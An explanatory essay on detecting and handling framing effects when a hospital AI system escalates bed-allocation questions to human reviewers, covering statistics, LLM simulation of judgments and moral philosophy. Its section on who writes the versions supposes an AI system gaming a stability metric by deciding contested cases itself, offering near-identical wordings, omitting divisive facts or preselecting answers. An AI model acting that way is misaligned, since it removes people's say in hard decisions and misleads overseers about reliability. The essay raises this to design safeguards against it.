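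A third rule flags a case if the estimated flip share is above a limit that depends on the stakes. One way to set the limit is to divide the staff time that further review takes by the time the hospital would give up to prevent wording from deciding the case. Suppose review takes two hours, and the hospital would give up 20 hours to prevent wording from deciding who gets a bed. Review is then worthwhile if the flip share is above 2/20, or 10 per cent. For a decision that staff can undo the next morning, the hospital might give up only four hours, which raises the limit to 50 per cent.

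When separate groups review each version, the gap between their verdicts gives only the minimum share of reviewers whose verdicts would flip. A gap above the limit therefore justifies a flag, but a gap below it does not show that the verdict is stable. Even without a framing effect, chance will produce a gap of more than 10 points roughly one time in six when 100 reviewers see each version.

The rules disagree even when sampling error plays no part. In this table, 100 reviewers answer both wordings, the hospital knows the true shares, and any flips caused by wording go one way:

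| Yes to "give" and to "take" | Any changed verdict | Reversed majority | Flip share above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% and 44% | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 51% and 49% | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| 95% and 60% | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| 60% and 60%, no one swayed | Flag | No flag | No flag |

A hospital that relies on one reviewer per case should use the flip share, because each flip changes an outcome. A hospital with large panels should look for reversed majorities. A single changed verdict is a reason to look more closely at a case, but it is too common to count as a finding.

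### How many reviewers a test needs

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between two versions at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the hospital needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

reviewers per version. For shares of 62 and 44 per cent, n is 117. The hospital's 100 reviewers per version gave it about a 74 per cent chance. Halving the gap makes n about four times as large, so the 480 reviewers per version needed for a 9-point gap would mean 960 people for one bed.

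Asking one reviewer again takes much less effort, but a changed verdict is weak evidence that the wording mattered. Suppose the hospital makes three comparisons between wordings and flags the question if the verdict changes in any of them. With retest disagreement of 14 per cent and independent comparisons, it would flag 1 − 0.86³ = 36 per cent of questions where wording has no effect. If wording increased disagreement to 24 per cent, it would flag 56 per cent. If one question in five were that sensitive to wording, only 28 per cent of the flags would be correct.

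Three comparisons that all start from the same first answer are not independent, and their false-alarm rate is closer to 25 per cent. Requiring two changed verdicts out of three independent comparisons lowers the rate to 5 per cent, but the hospital would catch only 15 per cent of the sensitive questions.

### Randomising real escalations

A hospital that escalates many cases can spread the experiment across them. For each case, the system picks one of the approved versions at random. No case needs extra reviewers, and after a year the hospital can compare the verdicts given under "give" with those under "take". With 1,000 cases and one reviewer each, it would have 500 verdicts per version, enough to detect an average effect of 9 points.

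For this to work, a yes must mean the same thing in every case, such as moving the patient who already has the bed. The hospital must also be willing to use each version on its own, since each will decide real cases.

If panels decide the cases, the hospital can show the whole panel one version or divide the panel between two. Dividing it gives a more precise estimate because both groups judge the same patients. But the panel's vote then mixes two versions, and the hospital cannot tell what either would have produced on its own. Showing each panel only one version avoids this problem, but the estimate is less precise because verdicts on the same case tend to agree.

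Sauter and Schirmer (2026) give an idea of that cost in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They asked 132 people about 20 moral dilemmas in which someone could break a rule to prevent harm. Each person saw one variation of each dilemma. The variation might stress the consequences, describe the suffering vividly or replace strangers with family. These variations change morally relevant features or emphasis, so the results do not measure framing effects, but the hospital would face the same statistical problem.

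Sauter and Schirmer used a *multilevel model*, which estimates the effect of a variation while allowing for differences between people and between dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, 61 per cent of people chose to break the rule in the basic version and 71 to 75 per cent did in the variations. Choices varied more between dilemmas than between people. In the basic version, the share breaking the rule would range from 31 to 84 per cent between dilemmas one standard deviation below and above the average, compared with 47 to 73 per cent between people the same distance from the average. If intensive-care cases differ as much as these dilemmas, five verdicts on one case provide about as much information as two or three verdicts on separate cases.

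### Estimating sensitivity by type of question

The hospital needs to know which questions are sensitive to framing, as well as how sensitive they are on average. It could divide its escalations into ten types, such as withdrawing treatment, admitting one of two waiting patients, or overriding a relative's wishes. But 1,000 verdicts would leave only about 50 per version for each type, enough to reliably detect only gaps of 28 points or more.

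A multilevel model makes better use of these small groups. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a yes = α + case + reviewer + (β + type) × version,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. α sets the overall level, and the case and reviewer terms allow some cases and some people to attract more yeses. β is the average effect of the version, and the type term is the amount by which one type of question departs from that average. Sauter and Schirmer's model has no such term. It assumes that a variation has the same effect in every dilemma, so it can't identify the fragile ones.

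The model estimates each type's effect by combining that type's own data with the average for all types. The share of weight on the type's own data is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across types and s is the standard error of this type's estimate. Suppose the average effect is 6 points, τ is 8 points, and questions about withdrawing treatment show a gap of 18 points. With 50 verdicts per version, s is about 10 points and w is 0.40, so the model's estimate is 0.40 × 18 + 0.60 × 6, or about 11 points. With 200 verdicts per version, w rises to 0.73 and the estimate to 15 points.

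The model pulls an extreme result towards the average unless there is enough data behind it, which protects against the worst errors from comparing many small groups. It also gives a probability that the true effect exceeds the limit. If the limit is 10 points, the probability is 55 per cent with 50 verdicts per version and 87 per cent with 200. But a type with few cases will look average even if it isn't, so the hospital should not take a moderate estimate for a rare type as evidence that the type is safe.

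### Signs of a fragile question

The type estimate covers many cases, but the hospital also has information about the case in front of it. The most useful item is how close the vote was. If the one-direction assumption holds, the chance that "give" caused any particular yes is 29 per cent in the hospital's example. If that chance applies independently to each member of a panel of five that voted to move the patient, it is simple to work out how often "take" would have reversed the decision:

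| Vote for moving A after "give" | Chance that "take" would have reversed it |
|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 64% |
| 4 to 1 | 33% |
| 5 to 0 | 15% |

The 3–2 decision is an unstable escalation by definition, since it would probably have gone the other way under the other framing. The figure for a unanimous vote is probably too high, because agreement among all five reviewers suggests that the case is clearer than average. If all flips go one way, a panel that voted no after "give" would also have voted no after "take".

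The difficulty of a case is another sign that its verdict may be unstable. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people changed their answers mainly in cases that divided opinion. Within those cases, a person's consistency correlated at 0.43 with how far apart the two patients were by her own standards. The researchers estimated those standards from at least 300 answers per participant, more than most hospitals will have. Disagreement among reviewers is a substitute that is easier to measure.

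The amount of information in a case seems to matter less. In one kidney case, the patients differed in all five features, but people still gave their usual answer 99 per cent of the time because nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Slow answers are only a weak sign of instability, as the correlation between people's average time on a case and their consistency was −0.16, on the border of statistical significance.

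These results concern changes of mind about the same two patients, and nobody has shown that the same signs predict framing effects on escalated questions. The inference is reasonable, though, because a small influence, such as mood or the choice of a verb, can change the verdict of someone who is nearly undecided. Consistent with this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that presentation order affected judgments of Switch, which people rated near the midpoint, more than judgments of Push.

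The reviewer's workload may matter as well. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make decisions in a conversation with a chatbot. Some first answered simple questions about their tastes, while others first had to compare and memorise linked figures. In a version of the disease problem, the framing effect was about 10 points after the simple chat and 36 after the demanding one, if we convert the results for an evenly split choice. A message about public transport showed a similar difference, but describing the same distance in miles or minutes did not, nor did three tests of status quo bias. The hospital should at least record how many cases a reviewer has already judged that day.

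### Can a language model pick out the fragile questions?

A language model could simulate a panel's answers to every version of a question within seconds. The hospital could then test with people only the questions whose simulated verdicts changed between versions. The evidence suggests that models can help rank questions but cannot measure how much a wording will change people's verdicts.

The most favourable evidence comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation was also strong for studies that became public after the model's training. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting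 Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. But the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with human effects and still be far too large or too small, because correlation measures only whether bigger predictions go with bigger effects. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and human effects in a framing experiment about government spending, but the simulated people overreacted at least fivefold. A hospital that applied its 10-point limit directly to such a model would flag questions on which people move by only 2 points. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) also found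 that models got the direction of several effects right, but the sizes varied between models.

Pilli and Nallur tested the screening task more directly. They gave models each participant's demographic details and chat, and asked them to predict the participant's decision. GPT-4.1's predictions reproduced all six effects that were statistically clear among people, but also wrongly showed an effect in three of the six conditions where the human result was not clear. The predicted effects were often far too large. Describing one of two college posts as a person's present job shifted human choices by about 23 points after the simple chat, but shifted GPT-4.1's predictions by about 98. Pilli and Nallur set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which may turn a slight preference into a unanimous one.

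Some of the model's three false alarms may reflect real effects that the human test was too small to confirm. The human gaps in those conditions were about 10 to 14 points, and with fewer than 50 people per group, the experiment had at most a 30 per cent chance of detecting gaps of that size.

Newer models are not necessarily better at this. With the same brief instruction, GPT-5 matched the human result in only 4 of the 12 conditions, fewer than expected by chance. Bang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol exaggerated the influence of party loyalty more than the two smaller models they tested did, and made members of the same party far too alike. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, similarly found that simulated respondents portray some answers as nearly universal. If a model turns a 55 per cent majority into a 95 per cent one,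 the hospital will overlook the close votes that most need testing.

Adding randomness to the simulated people's answers spreads them out but makes them too inconsistent. In Bang and colleagues' tests, one model's simulated people then agreed with their own earlier answers only 33 to 59 per cent as reliably as real people did. The hospital therefore has to retest real people to measure how often their answers change.

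Models also seem to do worse on moral questions than on many others. Sauter and Schirmer compared which dilemmas shifted most for 22 models and for their human participants, and found correlations between −0.33 and 0.61. GPT-5.1's correlations were close to zero for all three kinds of variation. With only 20 dilemmas, any correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the study cannot rank the models, but it gives little reason to trust any of them. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the conclusions of field experiments, but particular difficulty with ethical dilemmas and social norms. Accuracy was close to zero for 18 per cent of the conclusions, and running the model more times would not correct such consistent errors.

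Some errors would make a question look safer than it is. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes small wording changes that altered the meaning of a moral scenario. People rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally. A model that misses a difference this large may also miss a loaded verb in an escalated question.

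A bias that models have and people don't could make a safe question look fragile. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that most models tend to answer no however a question is worded, so rephrasing it can reverse their decision. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people show no such bias. If the hospital rewrote its question so that answering yes meant keeping A in the bed, the model's choice might change while the reviewers' stayed the same.

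#### Using predictions safely

The hospital can still use a model's predictions to decide which questions to test first, as long as it also tests some of the others. Otherwise it will never discover the fragile questions that the model misses. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) supports this caution. The study simulated people making moral choices and compared random questions with questions chosen to be most informative given the earlier answers. The targeted questions usually worked better when answers were only slightly noisy, but they did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, when a simulated person's values changed drastically and the cases had many features.

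Training on human results may improve the predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On unseen studies, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than the same model's did without this training. The hospital will have far less data, but it can use its own tested questions to work out how much to scale the predictions down.

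Predictions can also make the human tests more precise without replacing them. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive ways of combining predictions with human responses that leave the estimated effect unbiased even when the model is wrong. In one approach, the hospital records a prediction of each reviewer's verdict before assigning the reviewer a version, then adjusts the verdicts for the predictions. Random assignment makes the predictions alike in both groups on average, so a bad model adds no bias. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the verdicts, the hospital needs about 88 reviewers per version instead of 117, but if the predictions are useless, the number doesn't fall.

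### From escalation to flag

The hospital could combine these methods in the following procedure. The numerical limits are examples that it should set to suit its own cases.

1. **Fix the rules in advance.** Before the first case, the hospital approves the versions, defines the types of question and decides what a yes means. It also sets a limit for each level of stakes, such as a 50 per cent chance of a changed outcome for ordinary cases and 10 per cent for irreversible ones.

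2. **Classify the case.** When the system escalates a question, staff record its type and whether anyone could undo the decision. They also store the model's prediction of fragility before any reviewer answers.

3. **Draw the version at random.** The whole panel sees the same version, and its members know that the system chose the wording by chance. The hospital fixes the size of the panel and the deadline now, so that nobody can add reviewers after seeing an unwelcome vote.

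4. **Collect the verdicts separately.** Reviewers answer without seeing one another's verdicts, then complete the comprehension check.

5. **Estimate the chance of a different outcome.** Staff combine the vote with the latest estimate for that type of question, as in the table of panel votes, and flag the case if the chance is above the limit. Until a type has enough data, they use the average for all types and treat a one-vote majority as a flag.

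6. **Choose cases for repeated questioning.** These are the irreversible cases, those with a high predicted fragility, and a random one in 20 of the rest. If time allows, a second panel of new reviewers answers another version. If only the original reviewers are available, a random half answer another version and the other half answer the same version again, to measure retest disagreement.

7. **Stop when planned.** Testing ends at the chosen number of verdicts or at the deadline, whatever the results so far. If the second panel reaches a different outcome, staff flag the case and note how close both votes were, because two small panels often disagree by chance.

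8. **Update the estimates on a schedule.** If the hospital checked the same accumulating data five times and stopped at the first result below the 5 per cent level, its false-alarm rate would be about 14 per cent. It can instead plan two checks, halfway through the year and at the end, and require a p-value below 2.9 per cent at each.

9. **Correct for the number of types.** With ten types and a 5 per cent test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged types. To keep that share to 10 per cent in a single round of tests, the hospital ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 10 per cent. It finds the last p-value that is below its threshold and flags that type and every type ranked before it. If it also plans two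 checks a year, it reduces all the thresholds in proportion, to 0.58 per cent, 1.16 per cent and so on.

10. **Record enough to repeat the analysis.** For each verdict, the log contains the exact text, the order and default, the method of random assignment, the reviewer, the time taken and the cases she judged beforehand. It also contains any suggestion from the AI system, the predicted fragility, the reason for any flag, and the release of the software that wrote the question. Staff keep the unflagged cases too, and use the random one in 20 to count how many unstable escalations the procedure missed. They change the limits only for the next period, never for cases already in the log.

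## What should follow when a verdict changes under reframing?

Once the hospital has flagged a verdict, its staff know that another version of the question would probably have changed the outcome. The right response depends on whether the reviewers made a mistake, were close to undecided, or saw a good reason on each side, and the staff do not yet know which.

### Does framing make moral judgments unreliable?

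Philosophers have debated this mainly for *moral intuitions*, beliefs such as "moving him would be wrong" that people hold without inferring them from anything else. In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argued that framing effects make these intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and that people ought to know this. He concluded that an intuition formed in those circumstances is not justified unless the person's other beliefs support it.

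The nurse who said yes to "give B the bed" may still be right, but she can no longer base her verdict on how the case strikes her and has to be able to give a reason for it.

Demaree-Cotton replied that framing effects alone prove little, because no source of belief, including eyesight, is perfectly reliable. She argued that the reliability of a judgment depends on how likely the frame is to have determined it. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a 45 per cent chance of error was clearly too high, but he did not set an exact limit. Demaree-Cotton estimated that about 80 per cent of judgments would have stayed the same under reframing. She thought this was probably good enough for a belief to stand until someone finds a reason against it, though she admitted that she had no strong sense of where the limit lies.

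A flip share of 20 per cent actually implies fewer errors than that. Suppose the question has a right answer, reviewers see each of two versions half of the time, and *f* is the flip share. Reviewers who flip are right under exactly one version, so their flips make *f*/2 of all verdicts wrong. The others may all be right or all be wrong, which gives

f/2 ≤ share of correct verdicts ≤ 1 − f/2.

When *f* is 20 per cent, framing causes errors in 10 per cent of verdicts, and *f* would have to reach 90 per cent for framing alone to cause errors in 45 per cent. But even with *f* at 20 per cent, the share of correct verdicts could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, warns against treating the 80 per cent of verdicts that don't change as a measure of reliability, because people can give the same wrong answer every time.

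The average is also a poor guide to escalated cases. Demaree-Cotton expected framing to matter less in everyday morality than in experiments, because research outside ethics had found weaker effects when people had strong attitudes or a personal stake. Escalated cases are probably more like the experimental dilemmas than everyday morality, and flagging selects the cases whose verdicts are most sensitive to framing.

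Joshua May's book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) defended moral judgment more broadly, arguing that an irrelevant factor usually either influences a belief too little to matter or influences it in a way that leaves it justified. He thought that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) disputed his estimates and argued that framing would cause trouble even if they were correct. The meta-analysis that McDonald published two years later found a small corrected average effect but wide variation between experiments, which gives some support to both sides. Even a rare effect is a problem for the hospital if nobody can tell which verdicts it decided.

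In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton rejected an assumption she had previously shared with May and Sinnott-Armstrong, that if an irrelevant factor would have changed a belief, the belief must come from a defective way of thinking. In her counterexample, an experimenter makes a person angry. The anger makes a moral question feel important, so the person studies the details and concludes that someone suffered an injustice. In a cheerful mood, the person would have daydreamed and found nothing wrong. The person's careful conclusion is justified even though it depended on mood.

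Similarly, the word "take" might lead a reviewer to ask what care A would receive on the ward, which she would have overlooked after reading "give". Her "no" would then rest on a real consideration. Demaree-Cotton stresses that her example is hypothetical, so whether framing usually works this way is an open question. The hospital would also still have a practical problem, because two panels could each reason well and reach opposite decisions, with the choice of verb determining who got the bed.

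### How firmly people hold a verdict

Wording can change how strongly people hold a judgment without changing the judgment itself. Andow argues that this is itself a problem, because people reach moral positions by weighing intuitions against each other. In his example, John and Jane both think it wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement, and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, so they are likely to favour different benefits systems.

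Five reluctant yeses look the same in the hospital's log as five firm ones. The difference could matter if a colleague challenges the decision or the hospital drafts a general rule from its past verdicts.

Changes in strength and changes in verdict are harder to tell apart in the evidence than in the argument. In a study that Andow cites, the average rating of a trolley case with a trapdoor was 3.24 on a six-point scale under one order of cases and 2.12 under another. Order must have changed some verdicts, because Demaree-Cotton's table shows that 52 per cent of participants objected to opening the trapdoor under one order and 80 per cent under the other. The averages alone suggest that only strength changed, since both are on the same side of the midpoint. The hospital can measure the two separately by asking for a yes or no and then for a confidence rating.

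### Stable intuitions that conflict

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, doubts that framing effects show that judgments are unstable. Psychologists used to group framing effects with *priming* effects, such as the supposed effect of sitting at a dirty desk on people's moral judgments. Many priming findings failed to replicate, but framing effects have held up. Knobe proposes that people have several stable intuitions that contradict one another.

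When Knobe reads the disease problem, he feels that the certain option is right if the wording mentions lives saved, that the gamble is right if it mentions deaths, and that the right answer cannot depend on the wording. He feels all three at once, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer learns how it works. On this view, a reviewer may believe all along both that B's need should count, which the word "give" brings out, and that A should keep the care the hospital has begun, which "take" brings out.

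Knobe relies on the replication record and his own reactions, not on measurements of how stable each intuition is. Retest disagreement counts against the purest form of the view, because stable intuitions should give the same answer to an unchanged question. But the hospital can look for signs of each explanation:

| If the change comes from | Reviewers would tend to |
|---|---|
| A mistake | Withdraw one answer when they see both versions, and name what they had missed |
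| Near-indecision | Report low confidence, and change their answers even when the wording stays the same |
| A real conflict | Answer each wording the same way every time, and still feel both pulls when they see the versions together |

If the reviewer made a mistake, it should be corrected. If the reviewer was nearly undecided, a single verdict is weak evidence of what they value, so the hospital needs more verdicts. If the two considerations really conflict, more verdicts will measure the conflict without resolving it, and someone has to take responsibility for ranking the considerations. The hospital's figures suggest a mixture of these causes, because 14 per cent of reviewers changed their answer when the question stayed the same and 24 per cent changed it when the wording changed.

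### Showing reviewers both versions

The most direct response is to show the reviewer both wordings side by side and ask for one verdict. She may then notice that they describe the same transfer, and people resolve more of their inconsistencies when related cases appear together. This will not always work, because a fair number of people keep different answers even after comparing the versions. The joint display is also a new version of the question, and the order of the two wordings could affect her verdict.

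Research on AI agents gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of showing people alternatives. An agent that analyses data has to make many choices its user never specified, and it usually reports one result. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested a display that also shows the results other defensible choices would have produced. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics, estimated, for instance, how having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, then read AI-generated analyses and estimated again. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for another.

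When participants saw several analyses, they moved less of the way from their first estimate towards an extreme result (a drop of 28 percentage points) and ended closer to the median result. But they also read for 138 seconds longer and, on a nine-point scale, rated the material 0.67 points more difficult and its presentation 0.41 points more difficult. Going from three analyses to nine seemed to add little benefit.

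Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rarely thought of alternatives unaided. Only six named a specific variable or statistical model to change when asked what they would try next. This is a reason to show reviewers another wording instead of telling them to imagine one.

The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the single analysis was always the most extreme one available. The study also counts a move towards the median as an improvement. That makes sense for estimates, but there is no midpoint between giving B the bed and leaving A in it. One participant responded to the conflicting results by choosing the analysis that best matched their own beliefs, and a reviewer could do the same with two wordings.

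Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested cards that appear beside an agent while it works. Some cards name a decision the agent made without instructions, such as a formula it chose, and others suggest directions the user might explore. Sixteen employees of a technology company built small web tools or made short videos, once with the cards and once without. With the cards, their median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of rose from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, but their median rating of mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

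Participants liked cards about the current step but found suggestions about later steps tiring. While the agent was still working, several discovered decisions they did not want. The comparison condition had no side panel, so some of the benefit may have come from having anything relevant to do during the wait. Five participants also mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. Pu and colleagues measured how people worked and felt, but not whether the cards improved the finished tools and videos.

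Neither experiment used a value question. If a second wording took reviewers as much extra time as the path maps did, showing both wordings to panels of five would add about 190 hours of reviewer time over 1,000 cases, but only 19 hours over 100 flagged ones. So the hospital should use the joint display only for flagged cases, and show only the two wordings that produced different outcomes. It should also record each reviewer's first verdict beforehand, so that evidence of instability is not lost if the display changes the reviewer's mind.

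### Combining verdicts

If reviewers still disagree across versions, the hospital could average the results. Support for moving A was 62 per cent after "give" and 44 per cent after "take", so the average is 53 per cent and B gets the bed. This uses all the verdicts and does not let one random draw decide the case. But equal weighting is a choice that affects the result, because B gets the bed only if "give" carries more than a third of the weight. If the hospital also tested two close paraphrases of "take" and each scored 44 per cent, the average would fall to 48.5 per cent and A would stay.

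Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, analyse the choice of weights as a problem for someone who must decide on another person's behalf. The decision-maker knows what the person prefers under each frame but not which frame reveals the person's true preferences. She can assign each frame a probability of revealing them and choose the option with the highest expected value. If no single set of probabilities seems defensible, she can consider a range of them and choose the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest.

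The rules can disagree. Suppose staff score three options from 0 to 10 by how good they look under each wording, and that one of these options is a temporary bed for B in the recovery room:

| | Score under "give" | Score under "take" | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A, admit B | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Keep A, refuse B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Temporary bed for B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Equal weights favour moving A, but the worst-case rule, with any weights allowed, favours the temporary bed. When there are only two options, judged by vote shares instead of scores, the two rules always pick the same winner. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the hospital has found a compromise.

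Both rules assume one version reveals the reviewer's true preference. If every version shares a bias, or her values do not rank the options, no set of weights will recover her preference. The scores must also be comparable across wordings. Naik and Reck liken this problem to comparing one person's welfare with another's and do not claim to have solved it.

Relying only on reviewers whose verdicts stay the same under reframing avoids the need for weights. If wording pushes verdicts only one way, 54 per cent of these reviewers favour moving A. But the margin of error extends below half, and the method leaves out the 18 reviewers in 100 whose verdicts changed with the wording. If those changes reflect a real conflict, these reviewers may have seen more of the case than colleagues who felt only one side of it.

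A larger panel helps when members are nearly undecided, because their individual changes of mind tend to cancel out, but it can amplify the effect of wording if everyone reads the same version. The hospital can avoid this by giving each version to about half the panel. If 12 members of a panel of 25 read "give" and 13 read "take", they would move A about 61 per cent of the time. The outcome would no longer depend on which wording was drawn, but it would still be not far from a coin toss.

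Demaree-Cotton points out that an average flip share of 20 per cent could mean that framing sways everyone a fifth of the time, or that it always sways the same fifth of people. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between. If the same people are always swayed, the hospital could look for steadier reviewers for the panel, but if everyone is sometimes swayed, it has to change the procedure.

### Asking for reasons and deciding again

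Sinnott-Armstrong's argument and Demaree-Cotton's later view both support asking reviewers for their reasons, although neither author tested whether this works. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that an intuition needs support from other beliefs if framing could have changed it. Demaree-Cotton's later view implies that the hospital has to know how a reviewer reached a verdict before it can call that verdict defective.

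The reasons are most useful if staff check them against both versions of the question. "A needs a ventilator, and the ward has none" counts against the move whichever verb the question uses, so a reviewer who gave that reason could keep her verdict even if the word "take" made her think of it. "We should not take things from sick people" is much weaker once the reviewer notices that refusing B also withholds something from a sick person, and she might then reconsider.

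The evidence on reflection is discouraging, however. Academics still showed order effects after extra thought, and most analysts in Anthropic's trial gave the AI agent's arguments as their own reasons. Writing an explanation may also make a reviewer stick to her first answer. A colleague who read the other wording should therefore examine the reasons before anyone votes again.

### Leaving the question open

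When no response settles the matter, the hospital can choose the option that is easiest to undo and revisit the question later. This limits the harm from a fragile verdict, but the hospital is still making a decision, because some arrangement has to apply in the meantime.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, study how to set a default when nobody knows why people stick to it. In their model, a person leaves the default only if

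u(best option) − u(default) > γ,

where *u* is the value of an option to her and γ is the cost that she behaves as if she would pay for choosing something else. Some of γ may be real, such as the effort of thinking the choice through. The rest may be a mistake, such as an exaggerated idea of that effort. Let π be the share of γ that is real. Making a person choose who would otherwise have kept the default then changes her welfare by

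u(best option) − u(default) − πγ.

Suppose her best option is worth 3 points more than the default and γ is 5, so she keeps the default. If a fifth of γ is real, making her choose leaves her 2 points better off. If four-fifths is real, it leaves her 1 point worse off. She behaves the same way in both cases, so her choices cannot show which is true.

Goldin and Reck prove that making everyone choose is the best possible policy if π is low enough for everyone and the worst if it is high enough. When π is high enough, under some further conditions, the best default is the one that the fewest people reject. In their data on an American firm's pension plan, the firm should get employees to choose their own contribution rate if less than about 8 per cent of γ is real (roughly $160 for the median employee), and should set the default that the fewest would reject if more of it is.

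It is fairly clear that the reviewers' screen should not preselect an answer, since saving reviewers a few minutes is a poor reason to do so when patients bear the consequences. Removing the preselected answer still leaves a default on the ward, because A keeps the bed until somebody acts, so delay favours A. If B can safely wait four hours, the hospital can use that time to consult a second panel. If B cannot wait, postponing the decision means deciding against B without anyone having to justify it.

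Naik and Reck suggest a way to choose the interim arrangement. In their analysis, the safest default is the option a person would pick if nothing made it hard to leave the default. It performs well whether her attachment to defaults is a bias or a real preference. An extreme default, meant to push people into choosing, makes sense only if that attachment is assumed to be a bias. The hospital could therefore base each case type's interim arrangement on verdicts that reviewers gave with nothing preselected, and set a deadline for it. If neither choice is reversible, the hospital has to decide anyway and should record that the verdict was fragile.

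### When a stable verdict is wrong

Passing a framing test does not make a verdict correct. If every reviewer undervalues elderly patients, rewording the question will not reveal the bias, because it will affect their verdicts on every version. The hospital can look for shared biases by changing a feature that should not matter, such as a patient's sex or address, or by including reviewers who do not share the staff's background. These checks can find biases that reframing misses, but they cannot show that a verdict is correct either.

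A verdict can also be stable because reviewers did not read the question. Suppose 10 of every 100 reviewers click yes whatever the screen shows, while the other 90 answer as the hospital's reviewers did before. Support for moving A becomes 65.8 per cent after "give" and 49.6 per cent after "take". The gap shrinks from 18 to about 16 points, which makes the verdict look steadier. The estimated share of consistent choosers who favour the move rises from 54 to 59 per cent, which makes the case for B look stronger.

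A version in which yes means keeping A would expose reviewers who say yes regardless of the question, since they would now appear to favour A. Changing the verb again would not expose them. The hospital could also mix in an occasional case with an obvious answer. Response times help less, because an experienced doctor may settle an easy case in seconds.

### Who should write the versions?

If the hospital judges its AI system by how seldom reviewers' verdicts change, the system could score well without making any verdict more dependable, for example by deciding hard cases itself. Suppose it escalates 100 cases, 30 of them contested. If verdicts are unstable in half of the contested cases and 5 per cent of the rest, the overall rate of instability is 18.5 per cent. If the system then decides 20 of the contested cases without asking anyone, the rate falls to 10.6 per cent, although no question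 has become more stable and people have lost their say in 20 difficult decisions.

It could also offer versions that barely differ, leave out the fact that divides reviewers, or preselect an answer in every version so that most people accept it. Developers who repeatedly adjust a system to reduce flags may select for these behaviors without intending to or noticing. No study has tested for this in escalated value questions, so the risk is inferred from the incentive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention a related danger in data analysis, where an AI that produces many defensible results makes it easier for researchers to pick the one they want.

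The safest course is not to reward stability at all. The hospital can treat the rate of flags as information about its questions, and judge the system by whether it escalates the right cases and states the facts correctly. People should review a random sample of the cases that the system decided alone, to check for any it should have escalated.

The system should not have the final say over the versions either, nor should managers whose performance depends on the number of flags. A small standing group could approve them instead. It would include clinicians to check medical details that outsiders may miss, and patients' representatives to notice assumptions and loaded phrases that staff may overlook because they are familiar.

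Advocates for A and B should contribute wordings too, but their incentives can distort the test in the opposite direction. An advocate who expects to lose under the usual wording has a reason to write an extreme version to get the case flagged and force a second vote. Adding versions can also skew an average, as the extra paraphrases of "take" did. Each side should therefore submit the same number of versions, all containing the same facts, before anyone knows how the reviewers have voted.
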